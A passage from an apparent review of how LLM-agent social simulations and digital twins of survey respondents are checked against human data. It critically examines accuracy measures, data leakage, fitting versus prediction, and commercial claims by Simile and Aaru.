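The Flint crisis inspired the scenario, but the researchers do not compare the simulated rise in hospital visits, loss of contacts or official response with records from Flint or anywhere else. A comparison with Flint would have been difficult because Flint is a city in the Midwest, while the simulated town is an island of about a hundred people with two full-time officials. To test validity, a researcher would choose a real event with good records and build the simulation to match it, as some later projects have done.

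Even a close match with Flint would have been hard to interpret. The crisis received enormous press coverage, so GPT-3.5's training data very probably included accounts of it. Agents who distrusted the authorities and marched on the city hall might have been reacting to their simulated experience, or the model might have been reproducing those accounts.

### Limitations the researchers acknowledge

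Xiao and colleagues list six limitations, several of which are directly relevant to their results. The most important for the rumour experiment is that agents' reasoning deteriorates in long simulations. As an agent accumulates memories, its original character description influences its behaviour less, and the agents may all begin to behave alike. The residents in run D had a longer history than those in run E, so the two groups may also have differed in how much their reasoning had deteriorated.

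Xiao et al. acknowledge the risk of data leakage, since nobody outside the company that built the model knows what text it was trained on. They also say the model makes the agents unusually rational, despite the attempt to loosen its safety training. A frightened human population would probably make more mistakes than the agents did.

Xiao et al. also list randomness as a limitation. They say they controlled it through multiple runs and larger numbers of agents, but that individual decisions remain uncertain. They report repeated runs only for the ordinary day.

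They also tried a model with extra training in particular subjects. It performed better in those subjects but made the agents less varied, which could have distorted the town. They note that the field has no standard measure for evaluating simulations like theirs, so any evaluation is partly subjective.

Xiao et al. say that their experiments "verify simulation and prediction capabilities", but they never compared a prediction with a real event. They also suggest, more modestly, that the system could help with preliminary policy evaluations or with preparing surveys. This is reasonable if it means finding questions to ask. For example, a health department might notice that people in the simulation flock to the radio station in a crisis, and decide to ask real residents where they would go for news. It should not use the 131 per cent figure to decide how many staff the station needs.

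### Later use of the study

No one appears to have published an independent replication of the crisis simulation or a study that reuses the system. The survey *Large Language Model based Multi-Agents* (2024) lists the simulation among those for policy-making but does not test it. In *Do Large Language Models Solve the Problems of Agent-Based Modeling?* (2025), Larooij and Törnberg examined how 35 generative simulations had been validated, but did not include this one. *The PIMMUR Principles* describes reruns of five published simulations, all on other subjects.

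The simulation would be difficult to replicate now because the paper omits the location of the code, the values of α and β, and the version of GPT-3.5 the agents used. Another team could still repeat the design with a current model, add the missing control runs, and run each condition many times. That would test whether memories of a crisis make simulated residents more receptive to a rumour, even if the team could not reproduce the original figures of 0.234 and 0.074.

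## Simulated individuals compared with real people

Smallville's residents are invented, so nobody can check whether Klaus Mueller's answers are right. To avoid this problem, Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) built agents based on 1,052 real American adults and compared each agent's answers with that person's own. Their paper, *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, first appeared as *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People*, with agents that ran on GPT-4o. They have since revised it and rerun the agents on Claude Opus 5.5, a current model. The figures below are from the revised version unless stated otherwise.

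### Interviews with 1,052 people

Each participant first spent about two hours talking to an AI interviewer. The interviewer followed the script of an existing study, the American Voices Project, which begins with the person's life story and moves on to social issues. A language model decided when to ask follow-up questions. The transcripts averaged about 6,500 words.

The participants then answered the core questions of the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American attitudes, and took a test of the Big Five personality traits. They also played five economic games for real money and took part in five published experiments. Two weeks later they repeated everything except the interview.

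These agents are simpler than Smallville's. The software puts information about a person into the prompt and instructs the model to imitate that person. Some agents received the interview transcript, some the person's answers to other survey questions, and some both. For comparison, the researchers also built agents from demographic details alone, such as age, gender, race and political views. They withheld the answer to each question an agent had to predict, and dropped 27 survey questions that overlapped with the interview.

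### Normalised accuracy

People do not always agree with themselves. When the participants took the General Social Survey again, they repeated their earlier answer 79.5 per cent of the time. The researchers therefore judge an agent against that figure instead of against 100 per cent:

normalised accuracy = agent's agreement with the person ÷ person's agreement with their own answers two weeks later

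Agents built from interviews matched 69.4 per cent of answers, which gives 0.87 when divided by 79.5. The first version of the study reported 0.85, the source of the widely cited figure of 85 per cent. The last column of the table below shows each average divided by 79.5.

| Source of the predicted answer | Matches with the person's answers | Normalised accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 35% | 0.44 |
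| Most common answer in the sample | 59.3% | 0.75 |
| Agent with demographics only | 60.4% | 0.76 |
| Agent with survey answers | 69.3% | 0.87 |
| Agent with interview | 69.4% | 0.87 |
| Agent with interview and survey answers | 72.8% | 0.92 |
| The same person two weeks later | 79.5% | 1.00 |

A score of 0.87 is less impressive than it sounds, because giving everyone the most common answer already scores 0.75. Demographics add almost nothing to that. A more informative measure is how much of the gap an agent closes between the accuracy of the most common answer (59.3 per cent) and the person's own consistency (79.5 per cent). The interview agents close half of it and the agents with both kinds of information close two-thirds, which is still a substantial gain from knowing something about the person.

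Normalised accuracy can also exceed 1. Suppose someone answers a yes-or-no question at random, saying yes four times out of five. Two of their answers will agree 68 per cent of the time (0.8² + 0.2²). An agent that always says yes will match their answer 80 per cent of the time, so its normalised accuracy is 1.18 (0.80 / 0.68), even though it doesn't reproduce the person's inconsistency.

The interviews could have been shorter. The agents still matched 67.1 per cent of answers when the researchers randomly removed 80 per cent of each transcript. The transcripts contained direct answers to about one survey question in ten and a basis for inferring the answers to about four in ten. For instance, a participant who mentions being a full-time student probably has no supervisor at work.

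### Personality, games and experiments

Interviews and surveys also improved personality predictions. The average error on a five-point scale fell from 0.65 with demographics alone to 0.47 with both interviews and surveys. When participants retook the test themselves, their results differed from their first by an average of 0.30.

Giving agents a person's survey answers and two-hour life-story interview did not improve their predictions in economic games such as the dictator game, in which a player decides how much of a sum of money to share with someone else. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average error was 0.29 for these agents and 0.27 for agents given only demographics. Predicting the sample's average choice for everyone gave an error of 0.28, and participants differed from their own earlier choices by 0.21. The agents' choices were too close to those that would earn a player the most money,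 a bias that researchers call hyper-rationality.

This is the study's least encouraging result for simulating a society, because people in a society have to share, cooperate and trust each other as well as hold opinions. The games were the study's main test of such behaviour.

In the five experiments, the agents distinguished large effects from small ones well but greatly exaggerated their size. The correlation between simulated and real effect sizes was 0.92 for agents with both kinds of information, although five experiments are very few for a correlation. These agents overestimated the effects by a median factor of 4.9, and the demographics-only agents by 8.2. Researchers often use an expected effect size to decide how many participants to recruit. The number required is inversely proportional to the square of the effect size, so an effect inflated 4.9 times would lead them to recruit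 only about 1/24 of the participants they need.

### Digital twins and unfamiliar questions

In this literature, a digital twin is a simulated copy of a particular survey respondent. The largest test of these twins used *Twin-2K-500* (2025), a public dataset of about 2,000 Americans who each answered more than 500 questions about their background, personality, reasoning and economic preferences. In *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) invited these people back for 19 new studies, on subjects from hiring algorithms to luxury goods, and gave their twins the same questions. In all, 1,784 people took part, and the researchers compared 164 outcomes.

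Two measures were used to compare the simulated individuals, or twins, with the real people. Accuracy is 1 minus the average gap between the twin's answer and the person's, as a share of the scale's range. If a person answers 5 on a scale from 1 to 7 and the twin answers 6, the gap is one-sixth of the range and the accuracy is 0.83. The correlation, calculated across people for each question, shows whether people who give higher answers have twins who also do.

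| What the model received | Accuracy | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (random answers, no model) | 0.629 | 0.001 |
| No personal information | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| Demographics only | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| All of the person's earlier answers | 0.748 | 0.197 |

Twins given all of a person's earlier answers were no more accurate, within the margin of error, than agents given 14 demographic facts. They were better at telling people apart, but their answers correlated only weakly with people's real answers. The correlation was 0.197, which accounts for roughly 4 per cent of the variation between people on a typical question. The highest correlation was 0.232, from GPT-4.1 on its least random setting. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro did not do better.

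The 1,000-person study reports much higher correlations, but these are not comparable because, as Peng and colleagues explain, that study calculates the correlation across questions for each person. Most people agree more with popular statements than with unpopular ones, so an agent can score well by knowing which statements are popular. This is probably how the demographics-only agents reached a correlation of 0.73 on personality, even though their errors were no smaller than those from giving everyone the sample average.

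The twins' answers also varied less from one another than real people's did on 154 of the 164 outcomes. The twins were more accurate for people with more education, higher incomes and moderate politics. On average, their mean answer to a question was off by 0.35 standard deviations, about as good an estimate as asking ten real people would give.

Many people stick with whichever option is preselected, a tendency psychologists call the default effect. The simulated twins showed a strong default effect in a classic experiment but none in a newly designed one. The classic result was probably due to data leakage, with the model repeating a finding from its training data.

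### What the twins miss

A low correlation could mean that the twins lack something, or that people's answers are too changeable to predict. Ahn, Mao and Lee (2026), in *Item-Mean Surrogates*, separated these possibilities by reanalysing four datasets, including this one. They split each answer into parts:

answer = average answer to the question + general tendency + particular taste + noise

Suppose people rate jazz at 4 out of 7 on average and one woman rates it at 6. She may rate most things highly, or she may like jazz in particular. She may also have been in a good mood, in which case her rating will probably drop if someone asks again next month.

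Ahn and colleagues estimated the size of these parts from questions that the *Twin-2K-500* participants had answered twice, about four weeks apart. Noise made up 38.8 per cent of the variation around the average answers, general tendencies 6.4 per cent and particular tastes 54.8 per cent. Most of the variation between people is therefore stable but specific to the question. The model captured about a tenth of these particular tastes, while a person's own earlier answer to the same question captured 58 per cent.

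In all four datasets, predicting the average human answer for everyone was more accurate than using the language model's predictions. The comparison favours the average a little, because it is calculated from other people's answers to the same question. Researchers usually turn to a simulation when they have no such answers. But the result still shows that high accuracy is not evidence that a twin resembles the person it simulates.

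The earlier surveys contained more information than the language model used. Ridge regression, a standard statistical method for predicting from many variables, explained 15.4 per cent of the variation between people in *Twin-2K-500*, compared with 5.3 per cent for the language model. The regression had the advantage of being trained on other participants' answers to each question.

Training the model on human answers, known as fine-tuning, did not solve the problem. In the 19-study data, it raised the spread of the twins' answers from 63 to 93 per cent of the human spread, but the twins then captured less of what was particular to each person. Park and colleagues had more success with an open model, Qwen3.5-27B, whose agreement with participants rose from 69.0 to 75.2 per cent after fine-tuning. However, they trained it on other people's answers to the same questions it had to predict, and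 researchers will not have such answers for a new question.

### Why the two sets of results differ

Even after allowing for differences in the measures, the 1,000-person agents seem to predict people's responses more accurately than the twins do. Newer models are unlikely to be the main reason, since the first version of the 1,000-person study already reported 0.85 with GPT-4o. The difference in questions is a better explanation. The General Social Survey asks about politics, religion and family, and the agents were given interviews or related survey answers on the same subjects. The twins had to predict reactions to things that the people they modelled had never discussed.

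Ahn and colleagues found a similar pattern within a single dataset. The particular tastes the model captured accounted for 13.4 per cent of the variation between people on ten questions about support for government policies, but only 0.4 per cent on 29 questions about other matters. Similarly, *CFOs Meet LLMs* (2026) found that simulated copies of finance chiefs helped to predict the executives' individual survey answers, but that predictions were weak for those answering the survey for the first time, for whom there were no earlier answers to draw on.

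If this explanation is right, more personal data will help only when it is relevant to the question being asked. Such data need not be expensive to obtain. *Synthetic Personalities* (2026) used open models from 2026 to build twins from an existing German household panel, and reports results roughly comparable to those of twins built from specially collected interviews and surveys.

### Predicting groups instead of individuals

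Many users need estimates for a group rather than for a particular person. A health department may only want to know what share of residents would accept a vaccine, and errors about individuals can cancel out when their answers are combined.

Hu, Baumann and colleagues (2025), in *SIMBENCH*, tested this by combining 20 datasets of surveys, moral dilemmas, risky choices and other tasks, with participants from more than 130 countries. They tested 45 language models, which had to predict what share of a group chose each answer. The score compares a model's error with the error from assuming that every answer is equally popular:

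score = 100 × (1 − model's error ÷ error of the equal split)

The error is the total variation distance, which is half the sum of the differences between the predicted and actual shares. Suppose 80 per cent of people said yes and 20 per cent no. An equal split has an error of 0.30. A model that predicts 62 per cent yes has an error of 0.18, so it scores 100 × (1 − 0.18 ÷ 0.30) = 40. (The published scores divide by the average equal-split error for the whole dataset, so that evenly divided questions do not cause a division by zero.)

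The best model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored 40.8, about the same as the model in this example. Most scored below 20, and ten did worse than the equal split. These models date from early 2025 or before, and current ones may well score higher. Within each family of models, each doubling in size added roughly the same number of points. Giving models more time to reason made no meaningful difference.

The models predicted stated opinions better than choices, as in the 1,000-person study. They were especially bad at predicting conspiracy beliefs and Machiavellianism, the willingness to manipulate others. Companies train their models to avoid such attitudes, but a simulated population needs some people who hold them.

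Hu and colleagues compared 13 models before and after instruction tuning. Where people mostly agreed, tuning raised scores by up to 40 points. The benefit shrank as people's answers became more divided, and tuned models did worse than untuned ones once normalised entropy passed about 0.8. Normalised entropy measures how evenly answers are spread, from 0 when everyone agrees to 1 for an equal split. On a yes-or-no question, 0.8 corresponds to a split of about 76 to 24.

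This is probably because tuning rewards a model for finding one good answer, even when the public is divided among several. Elections and public controversies are usually closer than 76 to 24, so this training tends to interfere with simulating the questions people most want to study. Pew Research Center, which has run its own experiments, likewise says that AI estimates of public opinion understate disagreement and stereotype groups.

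### Simile and Aaru

Several companies already sell simulated respondents. Joon Sung Park founded one of them, Simile, with Percy Liang and Michael Bernstein, who co-wrote the 1,000-person study with him. Simile says clients use its agents to rehearse earnings calls, model the outcome of lawsuits and test policy changes. Bain Capital Ventures, one of Simile's investors, reports more than $200 million in funding at a valuation of $2 billion in its announcement *The Human Layer of AI*.

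Simile also says its founders' research proved that real people can be simulated "with high accuracy". The researchers were more cautious in Stanford HAI's *Simulating Human Behavior with AI Agents*, writing that current designs "must cover some distance before their use is reliable". The results of the games and the exaggerated experimental effects support the more cautious assessment.

The 1,000-person study is the main published evidence for Simile's approach. The researchers who ran it disclose that they have a stake in the company, though they collected the data before founding it. Academics can apply for the participants' survey answers and the agents' predictions, but the interviews are private, so outsiders cannot rebuild the interview agents. The polling company Gallup says it is independently validating Simile's method (Marlar and Ritter, *Gallup Begins Research on Simulated Responses*),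 but it is also Simile's partner. The 19-study test of digital twins covers a related method but not Simile's product.

Simile's rival Aaru builds simulated populations from data such as censuses and purchases. In its main published test, Aaru used simulated respondents to rerun the consulting firm EY's survey of 3,600 wealthy investors. Aaru says it did not see EY's results until its own run was complete. Across 53 questions, the simulated percentages differed from the real ones by an average of 7.1 points, and the median rank correlation was 0.90.

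Aaru presents one of the largest disagreements between its simulation and the survey as a success. In the survey, 82 per cent of heirs said they would keep their parents' financial adviser, while the simulation predicted 43 per cent. Aaru cites industry studies in which only 20 to 30 per cent do. The simulation was closer to what people do, though still at least 13 points off. But if Aaru counts agreement with a survey as accuracy and disagreement as insight into real behaviour, almost any result would count as a success. Aaru would make a stronger case by stating in advance which questions it expects the survey to get wrong.

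*A 21-year-old cofounder's sales pitch to clients* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that Aaru's forecast for a New York mayoral primary was also within 2,000 votes of the count. The article does not say whether Aaru published the forecast beforehand, or how its other election forecasts turned out. Aaru has not disclosed how its system works, and EY, which set the blind test, is one of its partners. The company invites prospective clients to check its simulations against surveys they have already run. This test is useful if the survey is unpublished, but the model may have been trained on a published one. Aaru concedes that it could not predict the behaviour of individuals such as Donald Trump and Jerome Powell, despite decades of their public statements.

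### From accurate answers to accurate interaction

Unlike a wrong answer in a survey, an agent's mistake in a simulated town can affect later decisions, because other agents see and remember it. Suppose each agent makes the same decision as its human counterpart 90 per cent of the time, and a rumour reaches the town hall only if ten people in a row pass it on. If the errors are independent, all ten decisions will be right only about 35 per cent of the time (0.9¹⁰).

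Small errors in simulating individuals can also change what a whole group does, as the sociologist Mark Granovetter showed with a model of crowds. In a small version of it, ten neighbours are considering a protest. The first will go alone, the second will go if one other person does, the third if two others do, and so on up to the tenth, who needs nine. All ten end up protesting. If a simulation gets nine of the neighbours exactly right but has the second wait for two others instead of one, only the first will protest.

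A simulation can get a group result right even when many of its agents are wrong, because the errors of agents that are too eager may cancel out those of agents that are too cautious. But agents that run on the same model tend to err in the same direction and vary too little. If a protest depends on one unusual person who is willing to go alone, a simulation that makes everyone more typical is likely to leave that person out.

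These tests would not detect such failures because they don't let agents influence one another. Hu and colleagues restricted their benchmark to self-contained questions and acknowledge that it misses interaction. Park and colleagues included economic games that involve other players, but scored each person's choices separately. An agent could match the person it simulates on every survey question and still give in too easily in an argument, as Isabella did when her neighbours suggested changes to her party.

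## Simulated groups and events compared with human data

The simplest way to test whether agents influence one another as people do is to put them through an experiment that groups of people have already completed. Agreement with the human results is stronger evidence if the researchers fixed the simulation before they looked at those results, because the simulation then predicted them. If the researchers adjusted the agents until the results agreed, they fitted the simulation, and the agreement shows only that some version of the agents can reproduce the human results. Most published comparisons fall somewhere between prediction and fitting.

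### Punishment, gossip and exclusion

In *Validating Generative Agent-Based Models of Social Norm Enforcement*, Cross, Haber and Yamins (2025) simulated two well-known experiments with GPT-4o agents. They began with a simple agent that summarised what had happened, assessed the situation and made a decision. They added components only when this agent failed to behave like the human participants.

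The first experiment, by Jordan and colleagues (2016), tested whether people trust those who punish selfishness. One player has $10 and gives nothing to another. An onlooker can pay $2 to take $6 from the selfish player. A newcomer, who knows what the onlooker did, then decides how much money to send the onlooker. The experimenter triples this money, and the onlooker decides how much to return. Human newcomers sent more to onlookers who had punished, and those onlookers returned a larger share.

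The simplest agents punished every time, which left no non-punishers for comparison. With 40 different personas, some agents stopped punishing, but newcomers sent about the same amount to punishers and non-punishers. Newcomers favoured punishers, as people do, only after the researchers added a step that prompted agents to consider the other player's intentions and past decisions. They then sent punishers 22 per cent more than non-punishers.

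This result was fitted, and the added prompts came close to describing it. An agent prompted to think about what its partner did is likely to treat punishers differently. The agents were also prompted to describe their approach to trust and fairness, which may help explain why those that punished selfishness also returned more money.

The second experiment was a better test because Cross and colleagues initially ran it with the agents they had developed for the first. In that experiment, Feinberg and colleagues (2014) had people play a public goods game in groups of four. In each round, players received ten points and chose how many to put into a common fund, which the experimenters doubled and divided equally. A player who contributed a point got only half a point back, although the group as a whole gained. In a second version, players could send notes about a group member to that person's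 next partners. In a third, they could also vote to exclude someone from a round.

The researchers looked for six effects from the human study, and the agents reproduced three. The agents contributed more when gossip was possible, with or without exclusion, and their contributions rose over time when exclusion was possible. But unlike people, they did not contribute less over time in the two versions without exclusion, and the threat of exclusion added nothing to the effect of gossip.

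The agents' score of three out of six, before the researchers tried further components, is the closest this study came to predicting human behaviour. A prompt to think about long-term earnings raised the score to five out of six. A prompt to consider emotions made gossip alone work better than gossip with exclusion, the reverse of the human result. The researchers chose the final agents from several versions because they matched the human data best.

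Cross and colleagues used these agents to predict the results of two new experiments. When the onlooker's decision would stay private, 48.9 per cent of agents punished, compared with 64.8 per cent when it would be public. In the public goods game, a discussion before each round raised contributions by about 7 per cent. The researchers tested these predictions only on agents. They attribute the difference of 16 percentage points in punishment to concern for reputation, and the remaining punishment to a sense of fairness. That would be a finding about people only if people punished at similar rates, and the researchers call for human trials.

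### Cooperation on a network

Agents can match a group's average behaviour without behaving like its individual members. In *Collective cooperation without individual fidelity in LLM agents*, Ferraz de Arruda, Gracia Lázaro and colleagues (2026) used LLM agents to repeat a large human experiment based on the Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which each player can cooperate or defect. Two cooperators earn 7 points each, and two defectors earn nothing. When a defector meets a cooperator, the defector earns 10 points and the cooperator earns nothing. The experiment used two networks, a grid of 625 players with about four neighbours each and an uneven network of 604 players with between 2 and 16 neighbours each. In each round, players made one choice that applied to all their neighbours.

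The researchers called the two choices "green" and "brown" so that the models would be less likely to recognise the game. They tried nine openly available models on the grid, found very different levels of cooperation, and selected the version of Llama 4 that came closest to the human data. Its average cooperation on the grid was therefore partly fitted to those data, but the researchers did not use the other network, the differences between players or their decision rules to choose the model.

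As in the human experiment, cooperation fell early, then levelled off, and was similar on the two networks. The table shows the share of rounds in which players cooperated. The spread is the standard deviation between players.

| Network | People, average | People, spread | Agents, average | Agents, spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grid | 0.368 | 0.170 | 0.291 | 0.069 |
| Uneven network | 0.405 | 0.158 | 0.314 | 0.148 |
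| Grid, new neighbours each round | 0.292 | 0.209 | 0.238 | 0.047 |
| Uneven network, new neighbours each round | 0.322 | 0.209 | 0.361 | 0.089 |

The agents differed from one another less than people did in all four cases, and much less in three. The researchers also calculated what would happen if every player cooperated at random at the average human rate. On the uneven network, this random baseline matched the distribution of human behaviour better than the agents did when neighbours were fixed, but worse when neighbours changed each round.

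The agents' decision rules differed more from people's. On the grid, agents that had just cooperated typically differed from people by about 0.4 in their probability of cooperating again. Agents that had just defected responded to cooperative neighbours in the opposite direction from people. Twenty repeats of the simulation gave almost the same curves, so it was consistently wrong about how people respond to each other.

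Making a fifth of the players choose at random brought some results closer to the human data but did not correct the agents' decision rules. Ferraz de Arruda and colleagues conclude that an average that matches the human data may be useful for forecasting under similar conditions, but not for predicting how people would respond to a new incentive. Those responses depend on the decision rules, which the agents got wrong.

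### Social movements and a hurricane

Events outside the laboratory are harder to simulate, because nobody controls what people knew or whom they met. Early attempts used social media, which at least records what people wrote. In *S³*, Gao, Lan and colleagues (2023) built agents from real users' posts and connections to simulate reactions to gender discrimination and nuclear energy. A language model inferred each user's age, gender and occupation from their posts.

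Mou and colleagues (2024), in *Unveiling the Truth and Facilitating Change*, simulated Twitter users during the MeToo movement and the protests over *Roe v. Wade*, the American abortion ruling. They used different numerical settings for each movement, including one that was 0.30 for MeToo and 0.10 for *Roe*. Researchers would not know which value to use for a future movement. Later platforms have simulated up to a million agents, according to *IntervenSim* (2026), but most still leave out how organisations respond to the public as an event unfolds.

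Unlike the water-pollution study, *Exploring Large Language Model Agents for Piloting Social Experiments* (Piao, Yan and colleagues, 2025) compared a simulated disaster with records of a real one. The researchers gave 100 agents, running on Qwen-Plus, profiles based on census data and placed them in Columbia, South Carolina, from 28 August to 5 September 2019, around the time of Hurricane Dorian. The model chose the kind of place each agent visited, and a standard formula from transport research determined the exact location.

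The human data came from SafeGraph, a company that collects records of visits to shops and other places. The researchers measured the average percentage error:

error = average of (|simulated visits − real visits| ÷ real visits)

The error was 12.73 per cent. Visits fell around 30 August and recovered in early September in both the simulation and the records. The researchers had not fitted the agents to the visit data, but they had supplied the timing by dividing the nine days into periods before, during and after landfall and changing the agents' description of their surroundings for each period. The simulation therefore tested whether agents given a description of a hurricane would go out less, and by how much.

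An error of 12.73 per cent is hard to judge without a simple forecast to compare it with. Suppose real visits are 100 on six days and 70 on the other three. A forecast of 100 for every day, which ignores the hurricane, has an average error of about 14 per cent.

The simulated landfall also coincided with Labor Day weekend, from 31 August to 2 September. Dorian was still near or over the Bahamas then and did not reach the Carolina coast until 5 September. Columbia is well inland, so the real fall in visits may have been partly due to the holiday. If so, the agents reduced their visits on the same days as real people but for a different reason. Comparing the same weekend in other years would help separate the two effects.

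The researchers checked for data leakage by asking Qwen-Plus how far visits in Columbia had fallen. It replied that it would need detailed data, whereas GPT-4o confidently answered 16 per cent. SafeGraph's data are also proprietary, so Qwen-Plus had probably not memorised the figures. It could still have read news reports about Dorian, which a question about a single percentage would not reveal.

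Piao and colleagues ran two other simulations and compared them with human studies, mainly on whether the results went in the same direction. Agents who received a basic income of $1,000 a month spent more and were less depressed, as in an American trial. In a simulation about gun control, 52 per cent of agents became more extreme when they heard only their own side, and 89 per cent became more moderate when they heard only the other side.

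The researchers say the gun-control result validates the idea that talking to like-minded people increases polarisation. The evidence from humans is much less clear. Among the studies they cite, Bail and colleagues (2018) found that exposure to opposing views on social media can increase polarisation, and Nyhan and colleagues (2023) found that like-minded sources on Facebook were common but not polarising. The agents may have been too easy to persuade, like Isabella in Smallville.

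### A heatwave and an invented epidemic

Piao and colleagues also asked 35 people to rate a day in their agents' lives. A component that made agents act on needs such as hunger, safety and company raised the average plausibility score from 4.71 to 6.65 out of 10. Xia, Kuang and Hu (2026), in *Empirical Grounding Improves the Realism of LLM Agents Simulating Human Behavior*, tested agents of this kind from the AgentSociety platform against records of how Americans spend their time. On a normal day, the agents spent much of their time on biological needs, and those with jobs hardly worked. Raters can evidently prefer a design that gets an ordinary working day badly wrong, although the two studies may have used different versions of the software.

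Xia and colleagues then gave each agent a typical schedule for its demographic group, taken from a national time-use survey. They prompted the agents to follow these schedules unless there was a reason to change them. They tested both versions on a heatwave in Philadelphia in July 2024, for which they had survey answers from 603 residents. They did not use these answers to build or adjust the agents.

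| Measure | Original agents | Agents with real schedules |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation with people's activities on a normal day | 0.528 | 0.912 |
| Correlation with people's activities in the heatwave | 0.349 | 0.836 |
| Size of the change between the two, as a share of the human change | 20.6% | 46.4% |

The improvement on a normal day was almost guaranteed because the agents' schedules came from the data used to test them. The heatwave correlation is a fairer test, but agents could do well on it even if they ignored the heat, since most people still sleep at night and work during the day during a heatwave.

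The last row measures how much the agents changed their behaviour, but not whether they changed it in the right way. Even the better version changed less than half as much as people did. Xia and colleagues report that these agents correctly spent less time on biological needs and more on leisure, but were least accurate about work and travel.

The size of the human change is uncertain because the figures for a normal day came from national time diaries, while those for the heatwave came from an online survey in one city. Survey respondents apparently spent more time working or studying in the heat, which may reflect differences between the surveys. Even so, this is better evidence than the hurricane simulation, because a model could not infer how 603 residents spent their day just from knowing that Philadelphia had a heatwave.

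*Local Predictability and Collective Fidelity in LLM-Agent Societies* (2026) describes earlier work that compared epidemic simulations with real infection and employment figures. In the simulations, a language model supplied the behaviour of representative groups, and the software drew individual actions from that behaviour.

Villaplana, Kwak and colleagues (2024), in *Application of Generative Artificial Intelligence for Epidemic Modeling*, invented a town called Skystead and a virus called Nazria so that ChatGPT would not rely on what it knew about real ones. The agents kept farther apart when they had government guidelines, and infections fell.

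Invented names make it harder for the model to recall a particular outbreak, but they also mean there is no human data to compare the results with. Such data might have exposed an apparent mistake. According to the paper, a contact leads to infection if a random number between 0 and 1 is above the infection rate of 0.1, which would happen 90% of the time. If the program works this way, the virus spreads far more easily than the researchers intended.

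### Chirper.ai and Mastodon

Chirper.ai is a social network, similar to X, on which language models run all the accounts. People create an agent by writing a short description. The model adds a backstory, and the agent then posts, comments and follows others on its own. *Characterizing LLM-driven Social Network* (Zhu, He and colleagues, 2025) compares about 7.8 million posts and comments from 65,856 of these agents with 16.1 million posts from 2024 on the largest server of Mastodon, a network used mainly by people. The number of Mastodon users is over 117,000 in the paper's abstract but 177,355 in its main text. Accounts marked as bots wrote about a quarter of the Mastodon posts.

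People who created Chirper agents could describe anything from an office worker to a talking dragon, and did not base the agents on particular Mastodon users. The study therefore compares two populations and does not test a prediction. Differences may come from the models, the agents' descriptions, the platform's software or the mix of languages. For instance, about 18 per cent of Chirper posts were in Japanese, compared with 4 per cent of human posts on Mastodon.

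| Measure | Chirper.ai | Mastodon |
|---|---|---|
| Average length of posts of up to 80 tokens | 42 tokens | 30 tokens (people only) |
| Posts with emojis | 23.2% | 3.3% |
| Posts that mention another account | 31.3% | 3.3% |
| Posts with personal information, average per account | 42% | 23% (people only) |
| Clustering coefficient | 0.095 | 0.149 |
| Accounts in the largest connected group | 76.4% | 26.2% |

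Zhu and colleagues checked 232,858 mentions that agents made of accounts outside the study's dataset and found that 99.83 per cent of the accounts did not exist. The paper's introduction applies this percentage to all mentions, which overstates the problem. Some errors were formatting mistakes, in which a username ran into the next word in languages written without spaces between words.

The researchers used automated tools to identify abusive posts. The most common kinds of abuse were similar on the two networks, with a rank correlation of 0.90 across only five categories. Harassment made up 1.5 per cent of the agents' posts and 0.4 per cent of those by Mastodon bots. Among agents whose descriptions contained nothing abusive, 31 per cent still posted something abusive.

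On average, 17 per cent of the comments on an agent's abusive post were also abusive, compared with 2 per cent on other posts. This resembles the way people provoke one another. However, creators can direct their agents to comment on particular posts, so some of the pattern may reflect human choices.

The two networks also differed in structure. Chirper.ai's lower clustering coefficient means that its agents formed fewer tight circles of contacts, but far more of them belonged to one large group whose members could all reach each other through follow links. Part of this difference may come from how the researchers collected the data. They found many of the agents by following links from one account to the next, which favours well-connected accounts. They took the Mastodon users from one server's public timeline, whether or not they had links to each other.

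An earlier study of Chirper.ai, *Artificial intelligence chatbots mimic human collective behaviour* (He, Wallis and colleagues, 2024), reported that 33,299 agents formed communities around shared languages, and that English-language agents also grouped by what they posted. People also tend to form communities with others like them. The grouping by content is the more interesting result, because agents with no common language have little to say to each other anyway. The lead author works for a company called Artificial Societies.

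The Decoder's article *Moltbook's alleged AI civilization is just a massive void* reports that researchers studied nearly 39,000 active accounts on Moltbook, a newer network for AI agents, and found no social dynamics like those of human communities, despite constant interaction. People could also post under agents' names, so the data are not purely the work of agents.

### Events after the training cutoff

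Researchers simulated the hurricane, the heatwave and the social movements after they had happened. This can make a simulation look better than it is, because the model's training data may include the outcome or because the researchers may have fitted the simulation to it. The first problem, data leakage, is very likely with a movement as widely reported as MeToo.

A test on an event after the model's training cutoff, the date of the latest text it learned from, would rule out leakage, provided that the agents could not search the web. The model could still use general knowledge about how people behave in storms, which a simulation needs, but it would not know how this storm turned out. To rule out fitting, researchers would have to publish their prompts, the number of runs, the quantity they are predicting and the error they would accept before the event.

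Researchers should also ask the same model for a forecast without running any agents. If that forecast is just as accurate, the simulation has not improved the prediction.

*SocietyBench* (2026) gives models an anonymised timeline of a real social event up to a certain date, then scores their predictions of what happened next. The best of six leading models scored 75.0 out of 100. Scores on one of the two scales varied by up to 21.4 points between events, so success with a single event is weak evidence. Because the events had already happened, a model might also recognise a famous one even without the names. The benchmark tests forecasting, not whether a society of interacting agents behaves as people do.

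No one appears to have published a test of interacting agents on an event after their model's training cutoff. A new laboratory experiment would be the easiest first test, since researchers can run one at any time. Cross and colleagues predicted from 400 simulated decisions that fewer onlookers will punish in private, and a human experiment of the same size could test this.

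## Surveys of how simulation studies check their claims

A minority of simulation studies compare their results with human data, as Xia and colleagues did in their heatwave test. Larooij and Törnberg reviewed 35 papers on generative simulations and found that only 12 used data from people as a main check on their results. *The PIMMUR Principles*, a September 2026 audit of 576 studies, found that 36.1 per cent made any comparison with human data.

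### Five kinds of check

Larooij and Törnberg searched the Scopus database in March 2025 and checked the references in the papers they found. They kept only papers that used language-model agents to simulate human social behaviour and in which the agents influenced one another. This excluded the 1,000-person study, whose agents did not interact. One person coded all 35 selected papers.

They sorted the checks into five kinds. Researchers may ask people or another language model whether the agents' behaviour is plausible. They may look for a well-known social pattern, as Orlando and colleagues (2025) did with the "friendship paradox", in which most people have fewer friends than their friends have on average. They may compare the results with data from people or, as a separate kind of check, with an earlier model. They may also test internal consistency, as De Marzo and colleagues (2023) did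 by changing the prompts to see whether their agents' network changed shape.

| Kind of check | Papers using it as a main check | Papers using it in support |
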